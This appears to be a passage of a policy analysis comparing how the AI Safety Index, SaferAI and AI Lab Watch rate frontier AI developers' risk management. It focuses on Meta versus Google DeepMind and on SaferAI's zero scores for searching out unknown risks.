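| AI Safety Index, overall | C | D+ | Public information and a company survey |
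| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | C | C- | Frameworks and related evidence |
| AI Safety Index, risk assessment | C+ | D+ | Tests that companies have carried out |

SaferAI's ranking differs from the others, but its gap is only one point. Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring explain part of its lead, but the scores for the four dimensions show that most of it comes from elsewhere.

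| SaferAI dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Effect on Meta's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | +0.25 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | +1.5 points |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | −1.75 points |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | +1 point |
| Total | | | +1 point |

Meta scores only slightly higher than Google DeepMind on risk identification, which includes risk modelling, because Google DeepMind covers more of the known risks. Google DeepMind scores well above Meta on risk treatment, which includes monitoring. Meta's overall score is higher because it does better on risk analysis and governance.

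AI Lab Watch gives credit for things SaferAI doesn't score. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), collects public information on what companies are doing about safety. One category is planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind gets 26% in this category and Meta gets 0%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

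The Index's grades for safety frameworks are harder to explain, because that area uses SaferAI's four dimensions. The reviewers saw newer documents, which is part of the explanation. Google DeepMind had added manipulation, misalignment and the risks of using models internally to its framework. Reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but thought it dealt inadequately with chemical and biological risks. Reviewers could also choose how much weight to give each indicator, so they could easily reach a different ranking from similar evidence.

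None of this is evidence that Google DeepMind does more than Meta to look for unlisted risks. SaferAI gave both companies 0% for unknown risks in July 2025, so that criterion did not affect which of them ranked higher. Google DeepMind's advantage in the other ratings could come entirely from its research, its planning and its tests for named dangers.

Another set of criteria probably wouldn't settle the matter either. Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric in 2024 with seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. One grader could reasonably mark a framework down on robustness for ignoring unlisted risks, but another might not think of it. Whatever its faults, SaferAI's criterion requires the scorer to consider unlisted risks.

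### How developers have replied

Google DeepMind's complaint that SaferAI had overlooked some of its safety efforts is right about the method, because SaferAI scores what a company has bound itself to do. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, has credited Google with some good safety research and attributed its low score to the lack of solid commitments in its policies. The two sides largely agree on the facts, but Google DeepMind wants the rating to credit its safety work even where it has made no commitment.

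The complaint would be more convincing if it included details of an open-ended search, such as who carried it out and what they found. A developer can publish these details without revealing how to misuse a model. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o tests included a finding, which makes it much better evidence than a general statement that a company does more than its framework says.

Companies can also describe unpublished practices in the Index's survey, which includes six questions on outside testing before release and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The Future of Life Institute can't verify the answers independently. It acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor transparency from one with poor safety practices, a problem SaferAI also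 has.

### What a row of zeros can tell us

Stelling and colleagues give eight of the twelve developers 0% for unknown risks and the other four 10%. Since the criterion makes up 5% of the overall score, it currently adds at most half a percentage point to the difference between any two developers.

The criterion is a good test of whether a developer has made a serious written commitment. None has, which is useful for a regulator to know. The criterion would also show a change quickly, because the first developer to write a good clause would score far above the rest.

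But the rating is almost useless for ranking developers by how well they search. It gives the same 0% to a company that tests every model with a large team, a company that tried this once in 2022 and a company that has never considered it. Even the difference between 0% and 10% may be misleading. Amazon scores higher than OpenAI because it wrote that red teamers can provide early insights, while OpenAI has recruited more than 100 outsiders to look for new risks in a single model. On this evidence, OpenAI seems more likely to discover an unlisted risk.

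SaferAI could fix much of this without changing its scores. Next to each score for unknown risks, it could add a short note on any open-ended search that the developer's latest system card or risk report describes. Readers could then distinguish a company that searches without having promised to from one that appears to do neither.

### Whether a developer could meet the standard today

A developer might reasonably object that nobody knows how to do what SaferAI wants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts the field's difficulties by cause: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to apply methods that people already agree on. Its 29 authors include three SaferAI staff members and one of the Index's reviewers, so the paper is not independent of the raters. But its categories help show which parts of SaferAI's checklists are difficult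 and why.

Developers that make no commitment to search seem to be failing to apply what is already known. OpenAI made such a commitment in 2023, and Meta promises workshops with a similar purpose. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's research from 2022 and a 2023 paper by Koessler and Schuett as sources of suitable methods. A developer could start with these methods and improve them as it learned what worked.

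It is harder to say how wide the search should be, because established practice fits general-purpose models poorly. Under existing safety standards, an organisation begins by stating what a system is for. The maker of a program that reads mammograms can do this in a sentence, then work through the ways the readings could go wrong, but a general-purpose model has no single use to start from. Most AI risk standards were written before such models existed, so they give developers little help in deciding which fields their testers should cover.

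There is also no consensus on how much searching is enough. SaferAI wants developers to justify their teams' time, access and expertise, but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues find in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that significant questions remain about what AI red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. A badly designed requirement could well produce what their subtitle calls "security theater", with developers running a token search before each release so that they can say they have done one.

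That is a good reason to be cautious about demanding 100%, but it doesn't explain a score of zero. A developer can promise a search and say who will do it without a scientific breakthrough. The unsolved problems matter mainly for the highest marks, which require a developer to show that its search is good enough, and no developer has come close to those marks.
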